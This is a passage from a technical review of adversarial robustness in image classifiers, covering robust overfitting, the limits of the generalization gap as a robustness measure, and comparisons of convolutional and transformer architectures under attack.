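4. **Undo the shift.** It returns to the original parameters and applies the update there.

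All images in the batch share a single shift, whereas PGD treats each image separately. The extra work adds about 8% to training time.

The purpose is to find a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. The best parameters for the training images differ slightly from the best ones for the test images. This difference raises the test loss only a little in a flat region but can raise it considerably in a sharp one.

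The method lowered robust test error at the best epoch and nearly removed the later rise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The figures below are for the pre-activation ResNet-18 under a 20-step PGD attack:

| Dataset | Best epoch, without → with | Last epoch, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 46.6% → 40.9% | 55.5% → 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.2% → 44.6% | 55.6% → 45.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.8% → 69.3% | 79.2% → 69.7% |

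The improvement at the best epoch matters more, because early stopping alone could have prevented most of the later damage. This improvement is smaller under stronger attacks. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, weight perturbation lowered the best robust test error by 2.0 points under 20-step PGD and by 1.4 points under AutoAttack. Combined with TRADES, it lowered the AutoAttack error by 3.1 points.

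Most of the reduction in the gap still comes from higher error on the training images. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, the gap fell by 40.9 points, of which 32.4 came from higher training error and 8.5 from lower test error. Wu, Xia and Wang found that the largest perturbation they tried, $\gamma = 0.02$, gave the flattest minimum and the smallest gap but made both training and test performance worse.

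### Is sharpness the cause?

Stutz and colleagues measured flatness by moving the parameters in ten random directions, by up to half the norm of each layer's parameters, attacking the images again each time and averaging the rise in adversarial loss. During an ordinary run, this average rise grew along with the test loss once robust overfitting began, so early stopping selects a flatter minimum. By the end of training, the average rise was 1.21 for ordinary adversarial training, 0.35 with weight perturbation and 0.32 with extra unlabeled images.

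Flatness alone does not determine robust error. Training with Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat minima, gave a rise in loss of only 0.28 but a robust test error of 58.6%. Because flatness is measured as a difference in loss, it can improve when a network merely becomes less confident. Label smoothing reduced the rise from 1.21 to 0.65 with little effect on error. The close relation that Stutz and colleagues found between flatness and adversarial loss may therefore partly reflect confidence.

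Newer work has not settled on a single cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists sharp loss landscapes and memorization of non-robust training examples as the key factors in earlier experiments. It describes early stopping and weight averaging (keeping a running average of the parameters during training) as only partial remedies. The table from Stutz and colleagues supports this for early stopping, since extra data lowers the error well below what early stopping achieves.

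The strength of the training attack also affects robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained with budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust overfitting was relatively mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets. This agrees with the earlier stability analysis, in which the attack's contribution to the bound grows with ε. The paper proposes a different explanation, based on the features that networks learn for each class.

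### Extra real images

Another common explanation is that the training set is too small, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness can require many more examples. If so, adding images should both lower test error at the best epoch and keep it from rising later.

Rice and colleagues added 500,000 training images from a larger collection, labeled by a standard classifier. The lowest robust test error of their pre-activation ResNet-18 fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. This was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping. Choosing a good epoch still mattered because the error was fluctuating over a range of almost 10 points. The average error over the last five epochs was 47.1%, which reflects this fluctuation rather than a steady rise from severe robust overfitting.

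With extra images, Stutz and colleagues found no such difference, as the early-stopped network and the final one both had a robust test error of 48.9%. The gap had fallen by 46.4 points from its original value, 32.5 from higher training error and 13.9 from lower test error. Training error rose because the network could no longer fit the original images as closely while learning from the new ones. Unlike with the rotation task, this looser fit came with a much lower test error, even compared with early stopping without the extra images.

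### Very large generated datasets

Generated images can replace real ones. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had seen only CIFAR-10's own training images. They trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES for 400 epochs and varied the number of generated images:

| Generated images | Robust test error at the best epoch | At the last epoch | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.63% | 54.71% | 9.08 points |
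| 50,000 | 44.29% | 51.15% | 6.86 points |
| 100,000 | 41.15% | 46.58% | 5.43 points |
| 200,000 | 40.09% | 40.89% | 0.80 points |
| 500,000 | 37.24% | 37.23% | −0.01 points |
| 1 million | 36.65% | 36.50% | −0.15 points |
| 50 million | 35.47% | 35.49% | 0.02 points |

These errors are measured under AutoAttack. Robust overfitting was nearly gone at 200,000 generated images and absent from 500,000 onward. The error at the best epoch also fell by about 10 points, so the extra images helped more than early stopping alone. As the dataset grew, robust training error rose and robust test error fell, and both changes narrowed the gap.

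With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, longer training became useful again. The final robust test error fell from 36.2% after 400 epochs to 32.7% after 2,400, and stopping early gave no meaningful advantage at any training length. Without generated images, the best epoch of a 400-epoch run with the same batch size was the 86th.

The longer runs also suggest that seeing the same images many times causes overfitting mainly when the network has little other data to fit. One fifth of the images in each epoch were originals, so a run of 2,400 epochs used each original about 480 times. The run without generated images had begun to overfit after using each original only 86 times.

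The benefit of more generated images levels off after 500,000 partly because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the network is too small to use them all. The training schedule also limits the benefit, since a 400-epoch run draws at most 16 million images from a set of 50 million. A larger network trained for 2,000 epochs on 50 million generated images reached a robust test error of 29.3%.

The quality of the generated images matters too. A million images from a faster, cruder setting of the same generator gave a robust test error of 42.2% instead of 36.7%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found that overfitting set in sooner on lower-quality generated data, even though the networks saw almost every generated image only once. Such a network has little opportunity to memorize individual images, but it can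 still learn flaws that the generator repeats across many of them. The measured gap would then depend heavily on whether the training error was measured on generated or real images.

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network on 500 million samples, with one original image for every seven generated ones, and reached a robust test error of 26.3% under AutoAttack. They also fitted formulas relating robust performance to network size, dataset size and image quality. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% as networks grow, given unlimited data of perfect quality.

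Some of the remaining error may come from the attacked images themselves. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that the network had misclassified. Using their answers, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed their original class. If the predicted limit is right, a network trained on unlimited perfect data would have essentially no generalization gap but would still be counted wrong on about 10% of attacked images.

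## Whether a small gap implies robustness

A small gap does not imply robustness. A network trained on unlimited perfect data has almost no gap, but so do some classifiers that fail on 90% or even 100% of attacked images, and an evaluator who knows only the gap can't tell these cases apart.

### Zero gap without robustness

A classifier that ignores the image and always returns "cat" is right on exactly 10% of CIFAR-10's training set and 10% of its test set, because both sets have equally many images of each class. No attack can change its answer, so its robust error is 90% on both sets and its gap is zero. If it gives all ten classes nearly the same probability, its adversarial loss is about $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on both sets, so its gap in loss is also zero.

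This useless classifier beats some much more robust networks on both metrics. After its long training run, the baseline network of Stutz and colleagues had a gap of 52.1 points and an adversarial test loss of 3.91, but it misclassified only 62.8% of attacked test images.

Undefended networks have a gap of zero when they misclassify every attacked image in both the training and test sets, as the one in *PRBench* did. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) got the same result in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* when they used PGD-10 to attack a CIFAR-10 network with 93.81% clean accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, their undefended network classified 7.89% of attacked test images correctly. Its gap was −0.46 points, so it was slightly less accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images.

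A large gap, by contrast, does settle something. Training error can't be negative, so

$$E_{\text{test}} = E_{\text{train}} + g \ge g$$

A network with a gap of 50 points must misclassify at least 50% of attacked test images. This holds even if the attack is weak, because a better attack could only raise the test error. A gap of 2 points guarantees only that the test error is at least 2%. A small gap is necessary for high robustness but not sufficient.

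A classifier can have both a small gap and a small robust error, at least in principle. Yang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 training images that have different labels and found that even the closest two differ by 0.212 in some pixel value, or 54 levels out of 255. Changing each image by up to 8 levels therefore can't make them identical. They proved that if all possible images with different labels are separated in this way, some classifier has zero robust error and hence no gap. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that classifier from 50,000 training images.

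### When the smaller gap belongs to the better network

Suppose network A has a smaller gap than network B. Writing each test error as training error plus gap shows that A has the lower robust test error exactly when

$$g(A) - g(B) < E_{\text{train}}(B) - E_{\text{train}}(A)$$

A's gap must be smaller than B's by more than A's extra training error. If A's training error is no higher than B's, any smaller gap is enough. If it is higher, the gap alone doesn't determine the ranking.

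Two of the CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues trained show the condition failing. They trained one with gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the other with adversarial training:

| | Gradient regularization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training error | 74.7% | 6.6% |
| Gap | 3.9 points | 49.9 points |
| Robust test error | 78.7% | 56.5% |

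The first network's gap is 46.0 points smaller, but its training error is 68.2 points higher, so its test error is 22.2 points higher.

This pair is typical of the study. Yang and colleagues report results for ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout, which make 45 pairs. In 39 of those pairs, the network with the smaller gap is the less robust one. The same is true of 39 of the 45 pairs among their ten Restricted ImageNet networks. Excluding the three CIFAR-10 networks trained without adversarial examples helps only a little, since the network with the smaller gap is still less robust in 15 of the remaining 21 pairs.

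Yang and colleagues write that undefended and gradient-regularized networks "generalize much better" than adversarially trained ones. This is true of the gap, but it would badly mislead anyone choosing a robust network.

They also tested whether dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improves robust training methods. One of the methods was robust self-training, which minimizes a weighted sum of clean and adversarial loss. The results for CIFAR-10 were mixed:

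| Method | Robust training error, without → with dropout | Gap | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 6.6% → 12.9% | 49.9 → 44.1 points | 56.5% → 56.9% |
| Robust self-training | 14.7% → 26.7% | 43.5 → 33.1 points | 58.3% → 59.8% |
| TRADES, λ = 3 | 5.7% → 16.0% | 47.7 → 35.0 points | 53.4% → 51.0% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 8.8% → 21.2% | 42.7 → 26.5 points | 51.4% → 47.7% |

Dropout narrowed every gap, but only the TRADES networks became more robust. With robust self-training, dropout shrank the gap by 10.5 points and raised training error by 12.0 points, the same kind of underfitting that the rotation task caused. On SVHN, dropout lowered the robust test error for all of these methods, so its effect depends on the data as well as the method.

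### The evidence from 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger test. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks with every combination of eight choices: three convolutional architectures, four training methods (standard, adversarial training, TRADES and MART), one or ten attack steps, four batch sizes, and whether to use each of adversarial weight perturbation, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. They then attacked each network's training and test images with PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255. The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points.

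They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was −0.78 between the adversarial loss on the training images and the generalization gap. Assuming no ties, this means the network with the lower loss had the larger gap in 89% of pairs. τ was −0.58 between the same loss and robust test accuracy, so the network with the lower loss was also more robust in about 79% of pairs.

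Both results can hold because the gap can grow by less than the training error falls. If each one-point drop in training error adds $s$ points to the gap, it changes the test error by $s - 1$ points. When $s$ is between 0 and 1, fitting the training images better widens the gap but lowers the test error. In the study by Yang and colleagues, $s$ was 46.0/68.2, or 0.67, going from gradient regularization to adversarial training.

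If $s$ is above 1, fitting the training images more closely makes the network less robust, which is robust overfitting. In the training run of Wu, Xia and Wang, training error fell by about 24 points after epoch 103 and the gap grew by 34 points, so $s$ was about 1.4. Both cases probably occur among the 1,344 networks. Kim and colleagues saw high robust test accuracy where the adversarial loss on the training images was between 0.5 and 1.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 to 0.61 for the correct class. They suggest that lowering the loss too far may harm generalization.

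The correlation of −0.78 is weaker evidence for that advice than it looks, because the gap is calculated by subtracting training error from test error. If every network had the same robust test error, the ones with the lowest training error would still have the largest gaps. A strong negative correlation would appear even though the networks were equally robust.

The choice of target matters for other measures too. Kim and colleagues calculated several properties of each network on its training images and correlated them with both targets:

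| Property | τ with the gap | τ with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Change in the output probabilities under attack (KL divergence) | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Rise in adversarial loss when the parameters move at random | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Rate of change of the outputs near an image | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Size of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels | −0.42 | −0.17 |

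A lower value in any row goes with a larger gap and better robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude from the gap that the KL divergence cannot indicate robust generalization. Someone who looked only at the accuracy column would instead conclude that it is useful to keep the output stable under attack, which is the idea behind TRADES.

### Which networks produce the correlation

The mix of networks affects these figures. Standard training has no attack steps to vary, so the design has seven combinations of method and steps. With three architectures and 64 combinations of the other choices, that gives 1,344 networks, of which 192 are undefended. About a quarter of all pairs match an undefended network with a defended one. The undefended network normally has the higher loss and the lower robust accuracy, so these easy comparisons could account for up to 0.25 of the 0.58.

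Kim and colleagues also fitted linear formulas that predict the gap, using only networks with an adversarial loss of at most 1.5 on the training images. That limit should remove the undefended networks. Each formula combined this loss with one other property. The fit is measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, and it was between 0.86 and 0.91. One of the best formulas was

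$$\text{gap} \approx 57.3 - 23.9 \times \text{loss} - 514 \times \text{gradient size}$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels of clean training images. An increase of 0.1 in the loss lowers the predicted gap by 2.4 points if the gradient size stays the same.

The linear formulas predicted robust test accuracy much less well, with $R^2$ between 0.04 and 0.48. Adding a property to a linear formula can't reduce its $R^2$ on the same data, so if these fits used the same networks, the adversarial loss on the training images alone accounted for at most 4% of the variation in robust test accuracy. The two could still be related, because a straight line fits poorly if accuracy peaks at a moderate loss and falls on either side.

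Predicting the gap accurately therefore helps little in finding the most robust network. To a large extent, the formulas predict how well each network fits its training images, which an evaluator can measure directly.

### Simpson's paradox

Pooling different kinds of networks can also reverse a trend, as in Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In the CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues, the dropout table includes four TRADES networks. In all six pairs of these, the network with the smaller gap has the higher robust accuracy, so τ between gap and robust accuracy is −1. Adding the undefended network and two trained with regularization instead of attacked images changes τ to +0.43. Those three have gaps below 5 points and robust accuracies of 0% to 22%, so every TRADES network has both a larger gap and a higher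 robust accuracy than any of them.

The gap could therefore be a reliable indicator of robustness for a team tuning TRADES, but it would usually be misleading for choosing among all seven networks.

The same problem affects attempts to predict the gap. One common measure of network complexity multiplies the sizes of all the layers' parameters. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, its logarithm ranged from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for a Wide ResNet. Its τ with the gap was 0.18 across all networks but averaged 0.37 within a single architecture. Differences in its raw values between architectures mostly reflect how large the architectures are.

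*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin, 2021) found a similar reversal among networks with ordinary training. Measures of parameter size predicted test accuracy well across the whole collection but could do poorly among networks of the same depth. Measures based on the shape of the parameters' distribution worked well at each depth but could fail when networks of different depths were combined.

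One partial remedy is to vary a single training choice, compute τ within each small group of otherwise identical networks, and average the results. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this method because large changes in architecture or training settings can dominate a single overall correlation. It also uses two targets for shifted images, the gap and a version without the training accuracy, so that it doesn't rely entirely on the gap, which rewards poor fit. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) gives another reason to separate the groups. A measure might rank networks well when only the learning rate varies and randomly when only the batch size varies, yet still get a high τ on the mixture.

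Kim and colleagues found that the results for individual groups varied too widely for their average to be informative. Part of that variation is unavoidable because when a choice has only two options, each group contains two networks, and τ can only be 1 or −1 unless they tie. When the choice was between one and ten attack steps, the average τ between adversarial training loss and gap was −0.86. Its standard deviation was 0.51, the same as for any mixture of 1s and −1s with that average.

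They therefore held one choice fixed and pooled the networks that shared it. With architecture fixed, adversarial loss on the training images still had an average τ of −0.78 with the gap, and its average τ with robust test accuracy was −0.56. With training method fixed, the averages were −0.58 and −0.52. So differences between architectures or training methods alone don't explain the two correlations. But the networks in each pool still differ in seven other choices, so this approach can't rule out Simpson's paradox either.

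### The RobustBench check and the study's limits

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 published networks from RobustBench, including transformers and networks trained on generated images. Adversarial loss on the training images and the size of the pixel gradient again correlated with the gap on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (|τ| ≥ 0.25). This supports a link between these two measures and the gap beyond small convolutional networks, but the analysis did not test whether the measures are linked to robust accuracy. Developers submit networks to the RobustBench leaderboard because the networks are robust, so the collection contains few of the weak networks that make a small gap misleading.

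The main experiment covers one dataset, one norm and one family of architectures. It uses PGD-10 because running AutoAttack on every network would have taken at least a year on six GPUs. Kim and colleagues compared the two attacks on 30 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The gaps under PGD-10 and AutoAttack were almost proportional for all but two of the networks, which supports using PGD-10 to measure the gap.

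### What the gap is good for

The argument for using the generalization gap is that a designer can split test error into training error and the gap to see whether the model needs to fit the training data better or generalize better.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) used the split to test whether networks whose output can't change faster than their input have too little capacity to be robust. This limit makes it possible to prove robustness without running an attack. The paper trained two such networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. One had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images even for perturbations of size 1, but both did much worse on test images at every perturbation size. Lack of capacity therefore didn't limit their robustness with 50,000 training images, though a much larger training set might still need a larger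 network.

Adding training data is the obvious way to reduce a large gap, and it worked in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Without the extra generated images, their network's training loss approached zero, so the gap accounted for nearly all of its robust test error.

The gap can also be used to predict how much extra data will help. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added up to 10 million generated images to the training data of four certified architectures. Networks that had a larger gap on clean images before the addition improved more in certified accuracy. The slope of this relationship was similar for all four architectures, but the intercept differed, so the same gap could correspond to different improvements.

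One of these architectures, SortNet, shows why a designer might accept a larger gap. The figures are for 3,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Clean gap, original data only | 4.16 points | 12.89 points |
| Certified accuracy, original data only | 39.72% | 37.44% |
| Best certified accuracy with generated data | 41.32% | 41.71% |

Removing dropout tripled the gap and at first made the network less robust, but with extra data it finished 0.39 points ahead of the network with dropout. Altstidl and colleagues note that small changes, including a different random seed, can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The lead is therefore too small to show that the network without dropout is better, but it had clearly caught up. Choosing the network with the smaller gap before adding data would have favored the one that gained less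 from the data.

### When a small gap is good evidence

A smaller gap is good evidence of greater robustness when the networks fit their attacked training images equally well. Yang and colleagues trained three MNIST networks by robust self-training, each with a different weight on the adversarial loss. All three classified at least 99.99% of attacked training images correctly, so their gaps of 2.27, 1.73 and 1.52 points were almost equal to their robust test errors. Ranking the networks by gap therefore gave the same order as ranking them by robustness.

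Comparisons within one method often come close to this condition. Luo and colleagues, who interpret a smaller gap as better robust generalization, tested a training method that reduces a network's reliance on image backgrounds. Setting the strength of the correction separately for each image gave a gap of 2.86 points and an AutoAttack accuracy of 54.56%, compared with 3.22 points and 53.73% when it was set once for each class. The more robust network had the smaller gap, but the difference of 0.36 points corresponds to only 36 of 10,000 test images, so the gap adds little here to the evidence from accuracy.

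A small gap is also evidence that a single network is robust if its robust training error is low. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, one network that Yang and colleagues adversarially trained had a robust training error of 0.05% and a gap of 1.92 points, so it classified 98.03% of test images correctly under attack. An undefended network with the same architecture had the smallest gap of the ten they trained, −0.28 points, but also the lowest robust accuracy, 86.01%.

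## What the metrics show when architectures are compared

When networks differ in architecture, ranking them by generalization gap can give the exact reverse of their ranking by robust accuracy. Luo and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with eight methods. The table gives their results for MART and their own method, HICAT, which reduces a network's reliance on image backgrounds. VGG-16 is an older design without residual connections, and WRN-28-10 is a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10.

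| Network | AutoAttack accuracy, MART | Gap, MART | AutoAttack accuracy, HICAT | Gap, HICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 44.27% | 3.60 points | 47.03% | 1.21 points |
| ResNet-50 | 49.05% | 4.57 points | 53.24% | 1.72 points |
| Inception-V3 | 49.59% | 5.91 points | 53.10% | 1.64 points |
| WRN-28-10 | 50.67% | 9.52 points | 54.56% | 2.86 points |

With MART, accuracy and gap both rise at every step down the table. A team that chose the model with the smallest gap would get VGG-16, the least robust of the four. With HICAT, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 swap places in both rankings, so ranking by highest accuracy still gives the exact reverse of ranking by smallest gap.

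Comparing methods on a single network leads to the opposite conclusion, because HICAT has both the smallest gap and the highest accuracy of the eight methods on each of the four networks.

The other methods follow the same pattern less consistently. In 40 of the 48 pairs of different architectures trained with the same method, the network with the smaller gap is less robust. In 92 of the 112 pairs of different methods on the same architecture, the network with the smaller gap is more robust. Pairs that include HICAT or its predecessor account for 52 of those 92. Among the other six methods, the network with the smaller gap is more robust in only 40 of 60 pairs, so even on a fixed architecture the gap is a fairly weak predictor of robustness.

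### Fit and generalization in the larger network

The accuracies above come from AutoAttack and the gaps from PGD-10, so adding them does not give the training accuracy. Luo and colleagues also report PGD-10 accuracy for WRN-28-10 and for a smaller network, ResNet-18. For these two, subtracting the gap from the test error gives the training error under the same attack:

| Network and method | Robust training error | Gap | Robust test error |
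|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HICAT | 40.72% | 2.07 points | 42.79% |
| WRN-28-10, HICAT | 35.27% | 2.86 points | 38.13% |
| WRN-28-10, MART | 34.23% | 9.52 points | 43.75% |

Replacing ResNet-18 with WRN-28-10 lowers the training error by 5.45 points and widens the generalization gap by 0.79, so the test error falls by 4.66. The larger network fits the attacked training images better, and most of that improvement carries over to new images. Replacing MART with HICAT on WRN-28-10 instead raises the training error by about one point and shrinks the gap by 6.66, so the test error falls by 5.62.

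Some of the paper's other tables probably contain errors. In one, the AutoAttack accuracies of four methods are all exactly 19.67 points higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, and exactly 40.60 points higher on MNIST. In another, WRN-28-10 beats ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by exactly 2.50 points for seven of eight methods. Separate training runs would almost never agree so precisely. The figures for the four architectures have no such regularity, but a replication by another group would be valuable.

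The paper's ImageNet results don't establish whether transformers are more robust. With HICAT, a vision transformer reaches 50.24% accuracy under AutoAttack and WRN-28-10 reaches 42.85%, but the stated perturbation budget is 8/255 for the transformer and 4/255 for WRN-28-10. If both budgets are right, the transformer is well ahead even against a stronger attack. If one is a misprint, the size of the transformer's lead is unknown. Luo and colleagues also used a separate training strategy for transformers, which could explain part of the difference.

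### The attack decides which family leads

Luo and colleagues report the generalization gap but not the adversarial test loss, and most other comparisons of architectures report neither. Such comparisons can show which network is more robust, but not whether its advantage comes from a better fit to the training data or from better generalization.

Liu and colleagues adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. They trained every network with the same optimizer, data augmentation and number of epochs. Under AutoAttack with the same budget, the four most accurate networks were all convolutional, with accuracies of 44.0% to 45.8%.

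The order changes under an ℓ1 attack. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, and the budget was 40 on the 0–1 scale. An attacker can therefore change 40 values by their full range, or all 3,072 values by about 3.3/255 each. Training against ℓ∞ attacks prepares a network for small changes everywhere, but not for large changes to a few pixels.

| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ1 | Correct under every attack |
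|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt (convolutional) | 9.1 million | 42.66% | 13.64% | 12.18% |
| ViT (transformer) | 9.8 million | 38.00% | 39.27% | 29.24% |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 23.5 million | 45.40% | 15.90% | 14.32% |
| ViTAE (transformer) | 23.2 million | 33.22% | 40.02% | 28.13% |
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 12.4 million | 38.18% | 46.14% | 33.54% |

ResNet leads PVTv2 by 7.2 points under ℓ∞ attack and trails it by 30.2 under ℓ1 attack. The same reversal appears in the two pairs of nearly equal size, ResNeXt with ViT and ResNet with ViTAE, so size doesn't explain it.

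The ℓ1 accuracies are probably too high, because they come from PGD alone. Under the ℓ∞ budget, accuracy was 7 to 11 points lower with AutoAttack than with PGD. A shift of that size under ℓ1 would still leave most of the 30-point difference.

Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tend to overfit the kind of attack used in training, but their own experiments suggest that the relevant design choice is more specific than the architecture family. When they reduced the patch width of PVTv2, a transformer, from four pixels to one, it behaved much more like a ResNet. Its ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 38.18% to 46.58%, higher than that of any of the 20 original networks, while its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 46.14% to 24.76%.

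CoAtNet, a network that combines convolution and attention, classified 30.30% of images correctly under every attack when it had three attention stages, 26.69% with one, and 27.64% with none. Attention therefore added about three percentage points at most. The version without attention was 13 points ahead of ResNet, so some other feature of CoAtNet must account for most of its advantage.

They propose that the difference arises because attention layers produce sparser weights, meaning that more of the weights are close to zero. They base this on the Rademacher bound for linear classifiers, which no longer depends on the number of pixels when the sum of absolute weights is limited. To test the explanation, they penalized that sum while training ResNet. Its accuracy under all the attacks together rose by only about two points, so sparsity alone probably explains little of the difference.

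On the same measure, ViT led ResNet by 4.7 points on ImageNet and 14.9 points on CIFAR-10. The proportion of ResNet's weights near zero was 92% on ImageNet and 15% on CIFAR-10. This fits the sparsity explanation, but the two datasets also differ in image size and in the number of classes and training images.

### Matching the training recipes

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier claims of transformers' greater robustness came from unfair comparisons. Some had compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a transformer that has about 86 million. Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. After ordinary training on ImageNet, both networks classified about 77% of clean images correctly.

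Developers usually train ResNet-50 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and little data augmentation. They usually train DeiT-S with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, and strong augmentation that distorts and blends images. Adversarial training with the usual DeiT-S settings failed at first because the augmented and attacked images were too hard to learn. DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. When Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, it reached about 44%.

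ResNet-50 could not use the transformer's recipe as it stood. AdamW made its adversarial training collapse, and strong augmentation made it unstable. The change that helped was to the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU and DeiT-S uses GELU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slope of GELU changes smoothly. Bai and colleagues suggest that the jump weakens adversarial training, which relies on gradients both to find the attack and to update the parameters. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255:

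| Network | Recipe | Clean | PGD with 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | ResNet | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | ResNet | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | Transformer | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | ResNet | 59.9% | 31.9% | not given |

Changing ResNet-50's activation function removed its nine-point deficit to DeiT-S under AutoAttack, leaving a difference of 0.01 points, or five images out of 50,000. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe also removed its advantage, by lowering its accuracy under PGD to about that of the original ResNet-50.

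Bai and colleagues count the activation function as part of the transformer's recipe, although it is a component of the network. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can reach this level of robustness without attention, but weaker evidence that architecture doesn't matter, since a small architectural change added nine points.

GELU does not help in every setting. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, found that the benefit of smooth activation functions depends on the dataset and the training settings. In particular, these functions work well only if weight decay excludes certain parameters of the normalization layers. Huang and colleagues kept ReLU in their own design.

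The training recipe may also affect how convolutional networks rank against each other. In Luo and colleagues' MART results, WRN-28-10 is 1.6 points more accurate than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. In Liu and colleagues' results with AdamW and ordinary adversarial training, a ResNet is 1.3 points more accurate than a Wide ResNet.

### Why RobustART favors transformers

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, compared 49 architectures on ImageNet and found that, at similar sizes and with aligned training, transformers resisted attacks better than convolutional networks. This appears to contradict the conclusion of Bai and colleagues.

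However, the main comparison used networks with ordinary training, and the ranking relied mostly on a tiny budget of 0.5/255. That is half of one pixel level, too small a change to store in an image file with whole-number pixel values. One transformer, ViT-B/16, withstood 22.3% of attacks at the smallest budgets, 0.06% at the middle budgets (which include 2/255), and none at the largest (which include 8/255).

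Bai and colleagues found the same thing for undefended networks. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a pixel level, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. With a budget of 4/255, both had 0%. The two studies therefore agree about undefended networks, and the disagreement concerns adversarially trained ones, which the 49-network ranking doesn't cover.

The ranking of undefended networks also depends on the attack and its strength. Tang and colleagues report that DeiT outperforms ResNeXt under PGD at 0.5/255 but does worse at 2/255. ViT outperforms ResNet under AutoAttack but does worse under the one-step fast gradient sign method.

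All the networks were trained with the same augmentation and number of epochs, but not the same optimizer. The convolutional networks used SGD and the transformers used AdamW, because transformer training fails with SGD. Using AdamW for every network would also have affected the comparison. It usually made ResNets less robust, but it raised the robustness of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, from 11.4% to 21.6% under PGD.

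The shared augmentation lowered the transformer's accuracy on clean images. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% with the aligned recipe and 75.1% with the recipe designed for it. But with its own recipe it withstood fewer attacks at the smallest budgets, 18.7% compared with 22.3% with the aligned recipe. Comparing networks under identical recipes can therefore give different results from comparing each under its best recipe. Identical recipes isolate the effect of the architecture under one set of conditions, while separately tuned recipes are closer to the choice a developer faces.

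### Separating capacity from design

A network's capacity is roughly how complicated a function it can fit. Researchers usually approximate it by the number of parameters or the amount of arithmetic per image. Larger networks tend to be more robust, as in Rice and colleagues' experiment with wider networks, so when the networks being compared differ in size, an advantage that comes from size can be mistaken for one that comes from design.

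Huang and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks to separate the two. In one experiment they changed only the block, the small group of layers that a residual network repeats, and kept the size almost constant. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. They trained all the networks for 100 epochs with TRADES and measured the accuracies under PGD with 20 steps.

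| Block | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 million | 56.78% | 29.76% |
| Bottleneck, which narrows the data before the main convolution | 265 million | 57.49% | 32.08% |
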